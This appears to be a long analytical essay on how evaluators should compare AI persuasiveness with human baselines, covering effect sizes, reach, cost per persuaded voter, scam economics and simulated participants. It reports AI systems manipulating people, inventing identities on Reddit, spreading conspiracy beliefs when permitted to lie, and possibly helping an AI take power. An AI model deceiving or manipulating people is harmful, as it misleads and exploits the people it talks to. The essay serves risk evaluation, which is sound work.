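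The samples could have agreed because everyone responds to a message in much the same way, or because people respond differently but in ways unrelated to whether they do paid surveys. To find out which, the researchers checked whether the subgroups that responded most strongly in one sample also did so in the other. Mostly they didn't, which suggests that the differences between subgroups were largely noise and that people do respond in much the same way.

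The statistician Andrew Gelman responded to this paper in *Treatment interactions can be hard to estimate from data* (2019), saying that all effects vary and the question is by how much. Differences between groups are hard to measure precisely. Suppose a study measures an average effect with a margin of error of 3 points. If half the participants are men and half are women, the margin for each half is about 4.2 points, and the margin for the difference between them is 6. The study could easily miss a real difference of 5 points. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix acknowledge that their subgroups were small and that they had no extra participants from rare populations. Both of their samples also consisted of Americans who had agreed to take surveys online.

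Even so, the choice of participants seems to matter less than the choice of design. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, reviewed projects in which researchers ran one experiment on many populations, or tested one idea with many experimental designs. The true effects typically had a standard deviation of 0.06 across populations and 0.23 across designs. On a scale with a standard deviation of 30, that is about 2 points and 7 points. The figure for designs comes from only two papers, and for some effects the variation across populations was as large as 0.69. But an evaluator whose human result comes from a representative sample and whose AI result comes from Prolific should usually worry more about comparators and message length than about Prolific. (A sample with unusually similar opinions can still inflate g, even if people move by the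 same number of points.)

### The UK, the US and India

Differences between countries may be larger. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini on 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. They measured four outcomes in each of three subjects, then compared how often each outcome occurred in each pair of countries. India differed significantly from the US in all 12 comparisons and from the UK in 10, while the UK and the US differed in 5. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or part with money, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs.

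These tests combine people who talked with the AI and people who read the information cards, so they don't show whether the AI was more or less persuasive in India. Suppose 40% of Indian participants donate after talking with the AI and 37% after reading the cards, compared with 12% and 9% in the UK. With twice as many people in the AI groups as in the card group, about 39% donate in India and 11% in the UK. The countries differ by 28 percentage points, even though the AI raises donations by three points over the cards in both.

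The tasks differed too. Indian participants discussed Indian policies, such as replacing farm subsidies with direct payments, and their bonus was ₹180, while others had $3 or £3. The researchers conclude that findings from one place do not necessarily generalise to another. That caution is sensible, especially since everyone in Gemini 3 Pro's first published safety test was in the UK. But these comparisons don't show how much the AI's own effect varies between countries.

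The guilt messages reviewed by Peng and colleagues had an average effect of 0.12 in the US and 0.32 elsewhere. After adjustment for other features of the studies, the gap shrank to 0.10 and was no longer significant. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, a meta-analysis of attempts to get people to eat less meat, found an average effect of 0.04 in North America and between 0.14 and 0.21 in other places. Americans may be harder to persuade, or researchers in other countries may have tested better messages.

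Sometimes the data can't separate such explanations. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* did not analyse target population, message type, delivery method and target behaviour together because the population was so closely tied to the other three. An evaluator can avoid this problem by taking the human baseline from the country where the AI is tested.

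### What people already think and know

Hackenburg and colleagues examined 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded, and only two clearly changed the AI's lead over human persuaders. One was initial opinion. The lead was 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for someone at the 75th.

The researchers suggest that this may partly reflect how far people's opinions could still move. Suppose an AI moves someone 20% of the way from their current opinion to full agreement, and a human persuader would move them 12% of the way.

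| Initial agreement, out of 100 | Human's effect | AI's effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.4 | 14.0 | 5.6 |
| 70 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| 95 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The AI's effect is 1.67 times the human's in every row, but its lead in points is 2.3 times as large at 30 as at 70, almost the same as the ratio of 8.7 to 3.7. If the 25th and 75th percentiles in the experiment were near 30 and 70, which is plausible for political opinions, room to move could explain nearly all of the difference. A developer would therefore find a smaller lead when testing a model on a popular policy than on an unpopular one.

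The other characteristic was knowledge of the issue. The AI led by 7.0 points among people who knew less and by 5.4 among those who knew more. This AI persuaded mainly by supplying information, so well-informed people probably heard less that was new to them. Knowledge may matter for dishonest persuasion too. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a study in which the effects of deceptive AI arguments varied with people's knowledge of the topic, involvement in it and prior stance.

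The size of the AI's lead therefore depends on the audience, but the AI was ahead with almost every audience. The 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics divided the participants into 49 groups. The lead was statistically significant in 45 of them, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human, depending on the class of persuader. So a finding that an AI is more persuasive than people probably applies to more populations than a finding that it is more persuasive by 5 points.

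This evidence is less extensive than the figure of 45 out of 49 makes it seem. The groups overlap, because each characteristic divides the same participants again. The participants had also all volunteered, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who wouldn't choose to have such conversations may respond differently.

### When the average hides the people at risk

Suppose a chatbot moves 95% of people by 1 point and the other 5% by 40 points. Its average effect is

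0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.95 points

Suppose a chatbot moves people by about 3 points on average, but moves 5% of them by 40 points. With a standard deviation of 30, its effect size is 0.10, at the bottom of the human range of 0.1 to 0.3. An evaluator comparing averages would conclude that the chatbot is less persuasive than a person who moves everyone by 4 points. But if a million people talk to the chatbot, 50,000 of them move much further than the person moves anyone, which would make the chatbot far more useful to someone running a scam.

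The average is the same as if the chatbot had moved everybody by 2.95 points. Researchers can't identify the people the chatbot moved by 40 points, because they never see how the same person would have answered without the conversation, and some people's answers change a lot anyway. The standard deviation of the final answers doesn't help much either, because it rises only from 30 to about 31.

Counting large changes works better. Suppose the changes in the control group average zero, with a standard deviation of 19 points, as in the earlier example where first and last answers had a correlation of .8. If we ignore the limits of the scale, about 1.8% of the control group would rise by 40 points or more, compared with 4.4% of the people who talked to the chatbot. With 800 people in each group, that is 14 people compared with 35, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluator would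 learn that some people are highly susceptible without knowing in advance who they are.

This works only if susceptible people take part. Someone with dementia, or in the middle of a mental health crisis, is unlikely to take surveys on Prolific. If the susceptible group were 1% of the panel instead of 5%, the count in the chatbot group would be about 20, and the evaluator could not tell that apart from the 14 in the control group.

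There is little direct evidence on how persuasive AI is with vulnerable people. Akbulut and colleagues leave the exploitation of vulnerable populations to future work and say researchers may also need to study settings such as mental health, companionship and romance. Some evidence shows that susceptibility can change. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people became less susceptible to persuasive AI after an exercise of about 15 minutes in which they played the part of a language model in training. Neither their self-reported understanding of AI nor their trust in it explained the improvement, so a questionnaire about AI may be a poor way to find the people most at risk.

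Ethics limits what researchers can do about this gap. Even with ordinary volunteers, the DeepMind team had to avoid real harm and afterwards correct the fictions it had told them, using a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. Someone with dementia might not be able to give informed consent, and might keep the false belief after the explanation. Researchers could still test whether an AI is unusually persuasive with vulnerable people when it argues for something harmless, but the result might not apply to a scam.

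Evaluators can also use AI models to play the people being persuaded. The DeepMind team did this, instructing some simulated participants to know little about the topic and accept advice readily. When told to manipulate, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants, more than twice the rate with real ones. The researchers think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently in conversation. *Train Yourself as an LLM* adds that tests between AI models may overestimate how easily people give in to the con artist in MakeMePay, a test that OpenAI used. But that comparison involved ordinary participants, and a simulation more gullible than they are could still underestimate the risk to someone who is confused or desperate.

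## Does a larger effect than a human's mean a greater danger of misuse?

A larger effect means a greater danger only if everything else is equal, and very little else is equal between a chatbot and a human campaign. An effect size describes only people who have received the message. Harm also depends on how many people the persuader can reach, how many of them engage, how long the effect lasts, how much the persuasion costs, and what other people tell them afterwards. It also depends on whether the message is false and what the sender wants. A model can therefore be dangerous even if it is less persuasive than a person, and may do little harm even if it is more persuasive.

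### Counting people

Several of these factors multiply:

people changed = people offered the message × share who take it in × share of those who change × share of the change that lasts

Suppose a campaign wants to win over a region with a million adults. It can invite them to chat with an AI that changes the minds of 4% of the people who talk to it, or run an advert that changes the minds of 0.5% of viewers. Per person, the chat is eight times as effective. But if only 0.88% of people accept the invitation, about 8,800 have the conversation and about 350 change their minds. If half the adults see the advert, about 2,500 change their minds.

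To match the advert, the campaign would have to get 6.25% of people to chat. If 0.88% chatted, the AI would have to change 28 of every 100 people it talked to, seven times as many as it does.

If the effects fade equally fast, how long they last makes little difference here. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, about 57% of the AI's effect on support for immigrants remained after five weeks, compared with 56% of the human video's effect. Those rates would reduce 350 to about 200 and 2,500 to about 1,400.

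### Who agrees to talk to an AI?

The effects in this example are invented, but the take-up of 0.88% is real. Chen and colleagues bought a Meta advert that offered people $1 to talk to an AI. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 had a conversation in which they made at least two statements.

Take-up depends on how much a person has to do to count. Of about 8,000 people, 248 (3.0%) took the survey that contained the chatbot, 102 (1.2%) wrote at least one message, and 73 (0.88%) met the strictest definition. The strictest figure is probably the most relevant to persuasion, because most of the 248 wrote nothing and saw only the chatbot's greeting, which contained no arguments. An earlier advert that offered no payment reached 14,523 accounts and produced 55 conversations with at least one message, or 0.38%.

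A political campaign might do worse than this, since people respond more readily to universities. It might also do better, because it could test hundreds of adverts, and the researchers spent less than $200 on each of theirs. Tadepalli reports that when one campaign in the 2026 US midterms had chatbots text voters, 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Those conversations lasted much longer than the 14-minute chats in which AI beat champion debaters, but an hour of occasional texting may not contain much conversation.

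### The cost of persuading one person

Chen and colleagues propose a baseline that includes reach. They divide the cost of getting one person to receive a message by the share of recipients it persuades, which gives a cost per persuaded voter. The human baseline is then what campaigns already pay to persuade a voter, so an evaluator doesn't need a value of g.

In their first experiment, the AI and the human video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points a month later. But participants had to watch the video, and real viewers pay less attention. The researchers therefore asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain if the video were a YouTube advert that viewers couldn't skip. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used 1%, which reduces the lasting effect to 0.05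 points, or one person in 2,000 viewers. Practitioners put the price at $50 per thousand views, so persuading that person costs $100.

For the chatbot, they assumed that the effect would remain the full 5 points, or one person persuaded per 20 conversations. With the unpaid Meta advert, a conversation cost $3.68, so each persuaded person cost about $74. The table also includes their other ways of finding people to talk to, and its last row gives the YouTube figure recalculated with the median expert's estimate.

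| Method | Cost per recipient | Assumed lasting effect, in points | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert, 1% of the effect survives | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta advert | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, participants from Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advert, 14% of the effect survives | $0.05 | 0.7 | $7 |

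The AI is cheaper only because Chen and colleagues assumed that 1% of the advert's effect survives outside the experiment. If more than about 2% survives, the advert is cheaper than any of the chatbots. The researchers chose the lowest estimate because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. Both are good reasons, but they also apply to chatbots. If only 14% of the chatbot's effect survived outside the experiment, each persuaded person would cost roughly $340 to $530.

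The chatbot's estimated effect probably needs a smaller reduction than the advert's, since someone who chooses to chat is at least paying attention. But nobody measured whether the people who came from Meta changed their minds. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because people from Prolific engaged with it more than people from Meta did. The term "persuaded voter" is also generous, since it covers someone who now supports lower tuition fees for undocumented immigrants but may vote as before.

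The discount also affects how many people each method could persuade. Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary campaign methods are much easier to scale. By their estimates, though, a month of YouTube adverts would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000, while showing the paid Meta advert to 130 million American adults would persuade 57,000. The two methods would therefore persuade almost the same share of the people who see the adverts, 0.050% and 0.044%. If 14% of the YouTube advert's effect survived, it would persuade about 294,000 people, and the conclusion about scale would be much stronger.

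Cost per person persuaded is a better measure of danger than the effect size g, because it accounts for how hard people are to reach. But it is currently too uncertain to use as a threshold, since one expert judgement can change the human baseline from $100 to $7.

Even a rough cost calculation can show when an AI's growing lead over humans is misleading. In March 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 points and a human advert raised it by 19.1. That August, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reported an average of 20.3 points for four newer models, but only 13.5 for the human video. The AI's lead grew from about 1 point to 7, although a conversation still persuaded as many people as before. A propagandist would have gained nothing from the change, but an evaluator whose threshold was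 a margin over humans might have concluded that AI had become much more dangerous.

### Why are there so few signs of AI persuasion outside experiments?

Several writers doubt that AI's success in experiments translates into influence elsewhere. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. The costs in the Meta experiment support this. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which about five cents paid for running the AI and the rest for the advert. A free model with the same effect would therefore reduce the cost per persuaded person only from $74 to $73.

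Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have volunteered their attention and may not hold their opinions strongly. Tadepalli cites the 2026 midterms as evidence. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, with Republicans responsible for about 90% of it, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign propagandists haven't done much better. In OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

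The election result is weak evidence about chatbots. Adverts in general elections hardly change votes, whether people or AI make them, and Republicans might have done worse without theirs. Even if chatbots were highly persuasive, their effect would be too small to notice in an election result at current response rates. If a campaign texted every voter, 1.7% replied and 4% of those changed their vote, the total shift would be 0.07 percentage points, whereas polls miss by four. The evidence from influence operations is more relevant, but it covers only those that OpenAI caught, and the report dates from 2024.

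Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, places current AI between the median person and the median professional persuader. Linch gives more weight to AI's apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments in which it beat professionals. That is reasonable in a forecast of harm, but impact depends on opportunity as well as ability. If nobody answers a chatbot's texts, for example, we learn little about how well it would have argued.

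Linch also describes a case in which AI had ample opportunity to persuade people. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum OpenAI used in its tests. The accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for persuasiveness, and sometimes invented identities, such as a trauma counsellor, to persuade people. Many of the limits on persuasion disappear when people have asked for an argument and the persuader is willing to lie.

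Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla also think that experiments overstate the political danger. The low response rates make this argument strong for elections, but it is much weaker for fraud, which Tadepalli's essay doesn't cover. The lack of visible effects may also not last. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI is reasonably likely to become better at manipulation than the best humans soon, and that this could do catastrophic damage by spreading false beliefs or helping an AI take power.

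### When labour or reach stops being the obstacle

People who worry about current models reply that AI removes a shortage of human labour. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes AI agents that can hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day. If each conversation took 14 minutes, one person could hold about 34 in an eight-hour day, so 3,000 would take almost 90 people. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, uses them even though he is "personally pretty against AI", because he saw chatbots as another way to make voters feel heard.

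The AI saves money, but less than the number of conversations suggests. At $20 an hour, 14 minutes of a person's time costs $4.67. If the campaign found people through the unpaid Meta advert and the person was as persuasive as the AI, each persuaded voter would cost about $166, compared with $74 for the AI. The AI more than halves the cost, but can't reduce it much further because the campaign still has to pay to get people's attention. More labour also doesn't make people want more texts. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the industry consider political texts a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

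Reaching people is easier for an assistant they already use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. The psychologist Jacob Teeny gives an example in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*: someone asks about dinner, and the chatbot mentions that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. That user never agreed to a political conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* warns that people who gained control of these systems could exploit users' reliance on them to run mass persuasion campaigns.

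The covert chatbot tested by Velez and colleagues moved opinion by the equivalent of only one percentage point. Among a million regular users, that is 10,000 people, compared with 350 for the chat and 2,500 for the advert in the earlier example. The effect on each person is small, as the researchers say, but when it reaches every user it can outweigh a larger effect on the few who accept an invitation. This danger depends mainly on who controls the assistant. A fraudster or a foreign government with access to the same model, but not to its users, would still have to find an audience.

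### A weak scammer and a strong fundraiser

Scams show most clearly how a model less persuasive than a human can be dangerous. A fraudster can profit from a handful of victims, while a political campaign needs enough votes to change a result. If a scam takes $1,000 from each victim, a human scammer who costs $1 in wages per conversation and succeeds once in 1,000 conversations would only break even. An AI that costs five cents per conversation and succeeds once in 5,000 would make a profit of $750 per victim.

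This AI is far less persuasive than a human by any measure, so it would fall below a threshold based on the human effect. Yet the fraudster would spend $50,000 on a million conversations and take $200,000 from 200 victims. With human scammers, a million ten-minute conversations would take more than 80 people working full-time for a year and make no profit.

These figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of finding people to talk to. If that raised the cost to $3.68 per conversation, as in the Meta experiment, the AI would have to succeed about once in 270 conversations to break even. Fraudsters can usually contact people far more cheaply by sending unsolicited messages, but they too are limited by how many people they can reach. Real figures are hard to find. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI-generated content in scams and fraud well documented, but find little systematic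 data on how common or severe it is.

A model that is more persuasive than people is not necessarily more dangerous. The AI that beat professional fundraisers would exceed almost any threshold based on a human effect, but it asked only for small donations to a charity that participants could have looked up. The same skill would be alarming in an AI that asked for bank details, yet the measured effect would be the same if it raised the same amount.

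The same problem arises with beliefs. The models that Costello and colleagues allowed to lie could lower belief in a conspiracy theory as well as raise it. An evaluator who measured only how much beliefs changed couldn't tell a model that spreads conspiracy theories from one that refutes them.

The later effects did depend on whether the AI was telling the truth. The increase in belief reversed after the researchers corrected the false claims. Participants also wrote mock social media posts about the theory. Talking to an AI that refuted it made these posts much more accurate, while talking to one that promoted it had little effect. False persuasion may therefore spread less from person to person than its immediate effect suggests, and competing messages can undo some of it. But a correction may come too late to prevent harm, for example if a scam victim has already lost money.

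Larger effects can still be a warning sign, because persuasiveness and inaccuracy sometimes go together. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* (2025) reports that in experiments with almost 77,000 people, the AI's most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. A developer that makes a model more persuasive may therefore also make it less accurate, even if nobody intends to mislead.

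Hackenburg and colleagues do not treat their AI's advantage over human persuaders as a measure of danger. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2026), they write that the question is now "how, where, and on whose behalf this capability will be exercised".

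## How can an evaluator use human effect sizes without misreading them?

An evaluator can use human effect sizes soundly by measuring them in the same trial as the AI's, and by treating a large AI lead as a reason to investigate, not as proof of danger. Published averages still help with planning the trial and checking its results. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe how someone might misuse the model, and choose an outcome that matters in that scenario.
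2. Randomly assign participants to the AI, a human persuader or a neutral chat.
3. Before collecting data, decide how large a lead over the humans would matter, and what to do if the result is unclear.
4. Report the lead in its original units, together with g and the standard deviation used to calculate it.
5. If the lead is too large, or might be, assess the danger more closely before deciding on safeguards.

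### From a scenario to a margin

Suppose the developer in the running example worries that a pressure group will use its chatbot to text voters before a local referendum. The chatbot would replace experienced campaigners, so the developer should test it against them and have them type, as the chatbot would. The test could measure agreement with the proposal or, better, how people say they will vote. Neither measure would be much use if the worry were investment fraud. Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing a model in the high-stakes settings where people are likely to use it, because their results for policy, finance and health differed so much.

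The scenario also helps set the margin. Suppose the group can hold 10,000 conversations, and each extra point of average agreement brings one more vote per 200 people. A lead of 3 points over the campaigners would then win 150 more votes from the same conversations. If a couple of hundred votes often decide such referendums, 3 points is a reasonable margin. These figures are invented and real ones would be rough, but estimating votes is still a better way to set the margin than choosing 0.2 because Cohen called it small.

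This margin covers only skill. The developer would have to assess separately how many more conversations the chatbot makes possible.

The developer should also choose the statistical analysis in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the AI's lead over uncoached debaters at 4.6 points in one analysis and 6.0 in another that pooled the experiments differently. Both analyses are respectable, but with a margin of 5 points, the AI's estimated lead would have been within the margin in the first and above it in the second.

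### The running example, completed

The developer recruits 1,600 people for each of the three groups. Their answers have a standard deviation of 30.

| | Average agreement afterwards | Effect in points (95% interval) | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat | 47 | – | – |
| Expert humans | 54 | 7 (4.9 to 9.1) | 0.23 |
| AI | 59 | 12 (9.9 to 14.1) | 0.40 |
| AI's lead over the humans | – | 5 (2.9 to 7.1) | 0.17 |

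Each 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in either direction. The standard error of the difference between two groups is 30 × √(2/1,600), or 1.06 points.

The AI moved people 5 points further than experts who had the same task and the same kind of audience. An evaluator who only compared the AI's effect size of 0.40 with the 0.43 from the literature would miss this difference. Even in the comparison with experts, reporting g alone would be misleading, because the difference of 0.17 is below what Cohen called small, although the AI moved people about 70% further than the experts did.

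The trial shows that the AI is ahead, but it doesn't show whether the lead exceeds the 3-point margin, because the interval includes leads slightly below 3 points and many above 3.

A 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. An evaluator who cares only whether the lead exceeds 3 points could instead allow 5% at the lower end. This would raise the lower limit to 3.3 and change the conclusion, because the lead would now be shown to exceed 3 points. Both conventions are defensible, but a developer who chooses between them after seeing the data can pick the one that gives the conclusion they prefer.

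Adjusting for starting opinions would help more, and it requires only one extra question at the start. If people's first and last answers correlate at .8 and the estimated lead stays at 5, the adjusted interval is 3.8 to 6.2, entirely above the margin. The developer should plan the adjustment beforehand and still divide by 30 to calculate g.

### What should happen when the result is unclear?

An evaluator could use one of three rules for requiring a closer assessment: the whole interval is above the margin, the best estimate is above it, or any part of the interval is above it. The table shows the result of each rule for the running example and for two much smaller trials.

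| | 5-point lead, 1,600 per group | 5-point lead, 100 per group | No lead, 100 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | 2.9 to 7.1 | −3.3 to 13.3 | −8.3 to 8.3 |
| Assess if the whole interval is above 3 | No | No | No |
| Assess if the best estimate is above 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assess if any of the interval is above 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Requiring an assessment only if the whole interval is above 3 points makes it easier for a developer to avoid one by running a small trial. With 100 people per group, the AI would need a measured lead of more than 11 points to trigger an assessment. The cautious rule, which requires an assessment if any of the interval is above 3 points, encourages larger trials, because a developer can avoid the assessment only by measuring the lead precisely. If the AI and the experts are equally persuasive, the developer needs about 1,570 people per group to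 have an 80% chance of ruling out a 3-point lead.

The cautious rule also flags models that are below the line. If the AI's true lead is 2 points, ruling out a lead of 3 would take about 14,000 people per group, so most such models would get further review. That is acceptable if the result is a few more weeks of testing, but not if it is a ban.

Google DeepMind follows a similar principle for severe risks, applying safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a misuse threshold. It could not at first rule this out for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's ability to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but concluded after further analysis that the model was below the threshold. In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which triggered an alert. The company then tested the model on 13 challenges that were more realistic, and it completed none of them from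 start to finish.

The closer assessment of the chatbot could measure voting intentions, check whether the effect lasts until polling day, and look for deception in the conversations. The developer should also test the chatbot with better instructions, test a version without safeguards, and estimate how many voters would reply and what each persuaded voter would cost. During the assessment, the developer could block bulk political texting. Ordinary monitoring might be enough if the lead disappeared within a week and hardly anyone replied, but a lasting lead among voters who readily reply would justify stronger safeguards.

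### What education researchers use in place of Cohen's labels

Education researchers have been working out what standardised effects mean for much longer than AI evaluators have. *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research* (Hill, Bloom and colleagues, 2007) argues that there is no universal rule for judging whether an effect is large. The paper compares effects with relevant benchmarks, such as a normal year's progress, the gap between two groups of pupils, or the results of similar programmes.

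American pupils' reading scores rise by 0.97 standard deviations between first and second grade, but by only 0.06 between eleventh and twelfth. An effect of 0.10 is therefore about a tenth of a year's progress for a young child and more than a year's for a student about to leave school. Effect sizes also depend on the test. In randomised trials in elementary schools, the average effect was 0.07 on broad standardised tests, 0.23 on narrow ones and 0.44 on specialised tests, including ones designed for the programme being studied.

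In *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, Kraft (2020) proposes new cut-offs based on 747 randomised trials with standardised achievement tests. An effect below 0.05 is small, one from 0.05 to below 0.20 is medium, and one of 0.20 or more is large. Kraft also considers the cost per pupil, counting less than $500 as low and $4,000 or more as high. A cheap programme with a medium effect can therefore be a better choice than an expensive one with a large effect.

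AI evaluators can borrow the practice of matching the benchmark to the outcome, the population and the cost. Kraft also separates the effect of receiving a programme from the effect of being offered it. One tutoring scheme raised maths scores by 0.23 among pupils who received the tutoring but by 0.13 among everyone offered it, because only 41% took part. A study that pays people to talk to a chatbot measures the first kind of effect. To judge a campaign that texts strangers, an evaluator needs the second kind, which is the average effect on everyone texted.

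Kraft's cut-offs don't carry over to persuasion. Kraft had hundreds of trials with broadly similar outcomes, but persuasion researchers have no equivalent of a standardised reading test. The purposes also differ. Hill and colleagues caution that earlier results show what is attainable, not what is desirable. A school can reasonably buy a programme because it works better than most others, but an evaluator can't use the human average to decide how much persuasion society should accept from an AI.

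### What the published averages are still good for

A developer has to choose a sample size before having any data, and past results can guide that choice. Weiss, Somers and Hill, in *Empirical Benchmarks for Planning and Interpreting Causal Effects of Community College Interventions*, compiled earlier effects partly for this reason. For an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

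*n* = 15.7/*d*²

Detecting an effect size of 0.1 takes about 1,570 people per group, and detecting 0.3 takes about 175. A developer who planned for 0.43 would recruit only 85 per group, and a trial of that size would detect a true effect of 0.1 about one time in ten. Planning for a small effect is safer. *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (Kraft, 2023) reports that 36% of effects in randomised education trials were below 0.05.

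An evaluator can also use the averages to spot mistakes in an experiment. The experts in the running example moved people by 7 points, within the range of roughly 3 to 9 that the human literature suggests. If they had moved people by 25 points, the developer should have checked whether they were secretly pasting in text from an AI. An effect of zero would be just as suspicious, because it might mean the persuaders were unmotivated or badly briefed.

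Without this check, one result shaped expectations in education for decades. In the 1980s, students of the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that tutoring raised scores by two standard deviations. Kraft calculates that the effects in these small experiments, which lasted three or four weeks, were 8 to 20 times larger than those of recent programmes with daily tutoring for a whole school year.

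Finally, the literature suggests techniques to test. One is to frighten people while assuring them that they can do something about the danger, which would suit a fraudster. The evaluator could instruct both the AI and the human persuaders to use it. Whether it helps an AI still needs testing, because techniques that work for people, such as deep canvassing, don't always help chatbots.

### Is a human arm worth the trouble?

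A human arm costs less than an evaluator might expect. At 14 minutes each, 1,600 conversations take about 373 hours, which would cost £11,200 at the debaters' rate of £30 an hour or about £52,000 at the canvassers' £140. These figures exclude recruitment, preparation and waiting between conversations. Adjusting for participants' starting opinions would reduce the number of conversations needed.

Time is a harder constraint, since a developer may finish a new model before the trial of the last one is over. But the developer can reuse the old human results and test only the new model against a new neutral-chat group, with the same questions and the same kind of participants. Suppose the new model moves people by 14 points. Its lead over the earlier experts is 14 − 7, or 7 points, with an interval of 4.1 to 9.9. The interval is wider than before because it now includes chance differences in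 four groups, not two. The comparison also assumes that the experts would still achieve 7 points, so the developer should repeat the human arm from time to time, and sooner if the topic has been in the news.

Persuasive skill varies mostly between classes of persuader and only a little within them. With 40 persuaders, the variation within a class would hardly widen the interval in the running example, so the evaluator's main precaution is to specify the class in advance.

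AI coaching complicates that choice because it may make people more persuasive. After two four-hour sessions with the coaching tool, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, but the interval (−0.5 to 2.5) includes zero. If the limit is a 3-point advantage over humans, the AI exceeds it when compared with uncoached debaters (interval 3.1 to 6.1), but the comparison with coached debaters is inconclusive (2.5 to 5.7).

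An evaluator should mainly compare a model with people who have had no help from AI. If the comparison were with people coached by AI, better coaching could shrink the model's lead without making the model any less useful to a propagandist. Adding a group of coached persuaders would show how much more dangerous a propagandist's existing staff could become with AI's help.

### Can simulated participants replace real ones?

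Several studies from 2026 tested how well a language model can play the person being persuaded, which is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people. So far, the results don't support using simulated participants to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from r/ChangeMyView, where people publicly acknowledge replies that changed their mind. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones and asked eight models, playing the original poster, whether each reply would change their view. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Half the replies had changed the poster's mind, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged about 80% of them persuasive, and GLM-4.7 about a third.

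Some of this error is probably unavoidable, since another person might also struggle to predict what will convince a stranger. But that doesn't explain why the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. *Wrong Together* (2026) warns that simulators may agree because they share an error, so running the test on several models can't replace running it on people.

Simulated participants do better when they start from a real person's opinion. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in the UK read Reddit comments on topics such as universal basic income, then asked six models to simulate each person. Five of the six models showed no significant overall bias in the final opinions when given the person's real starting opinion, but all six failed without it.

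Even with real starting opinions, the simulated people changed their minds more often than real people but by smaller amounts, and most models gave too few extreme answers. Both errors matter for a threshold because fewer extreme answers can reduce the standard deviation and so inflate g, while a shortage of large changes could hide the few people whom an AI persuades very easily.

Simulations can also rank persuaders wrongly. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading models with a "naive" persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. When an ordinary language model played the target, the naive persuader came first or second out of six, depending on the target's instructions. In one case, repetition moved the target's belief by 89 percentage points, while GPT-5's arguments hardly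 moved it.

The researchers also built a target that tracks several related beliefs and updates them by explicit rules of probability. The naive persuader came last with this target, as it should. The target's conversations scored 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for the ordinary simulations. But a language model gave these scores, and the new target was only slightly better at predicting what people ended up believing. The human participants talked only to GPT-5, so the study can't show whether people would rank the five leading models in the same order.

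A threshold depends on the size of an effect, which simulations estimate poorly. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) tested models on judgments of news headlines and found that they reproduced the presence and direction of effects, but not necessarily their size. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large collections of experiments in which simulated effects correlated moderately to highly with human ones but were too large. In one collection, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people.

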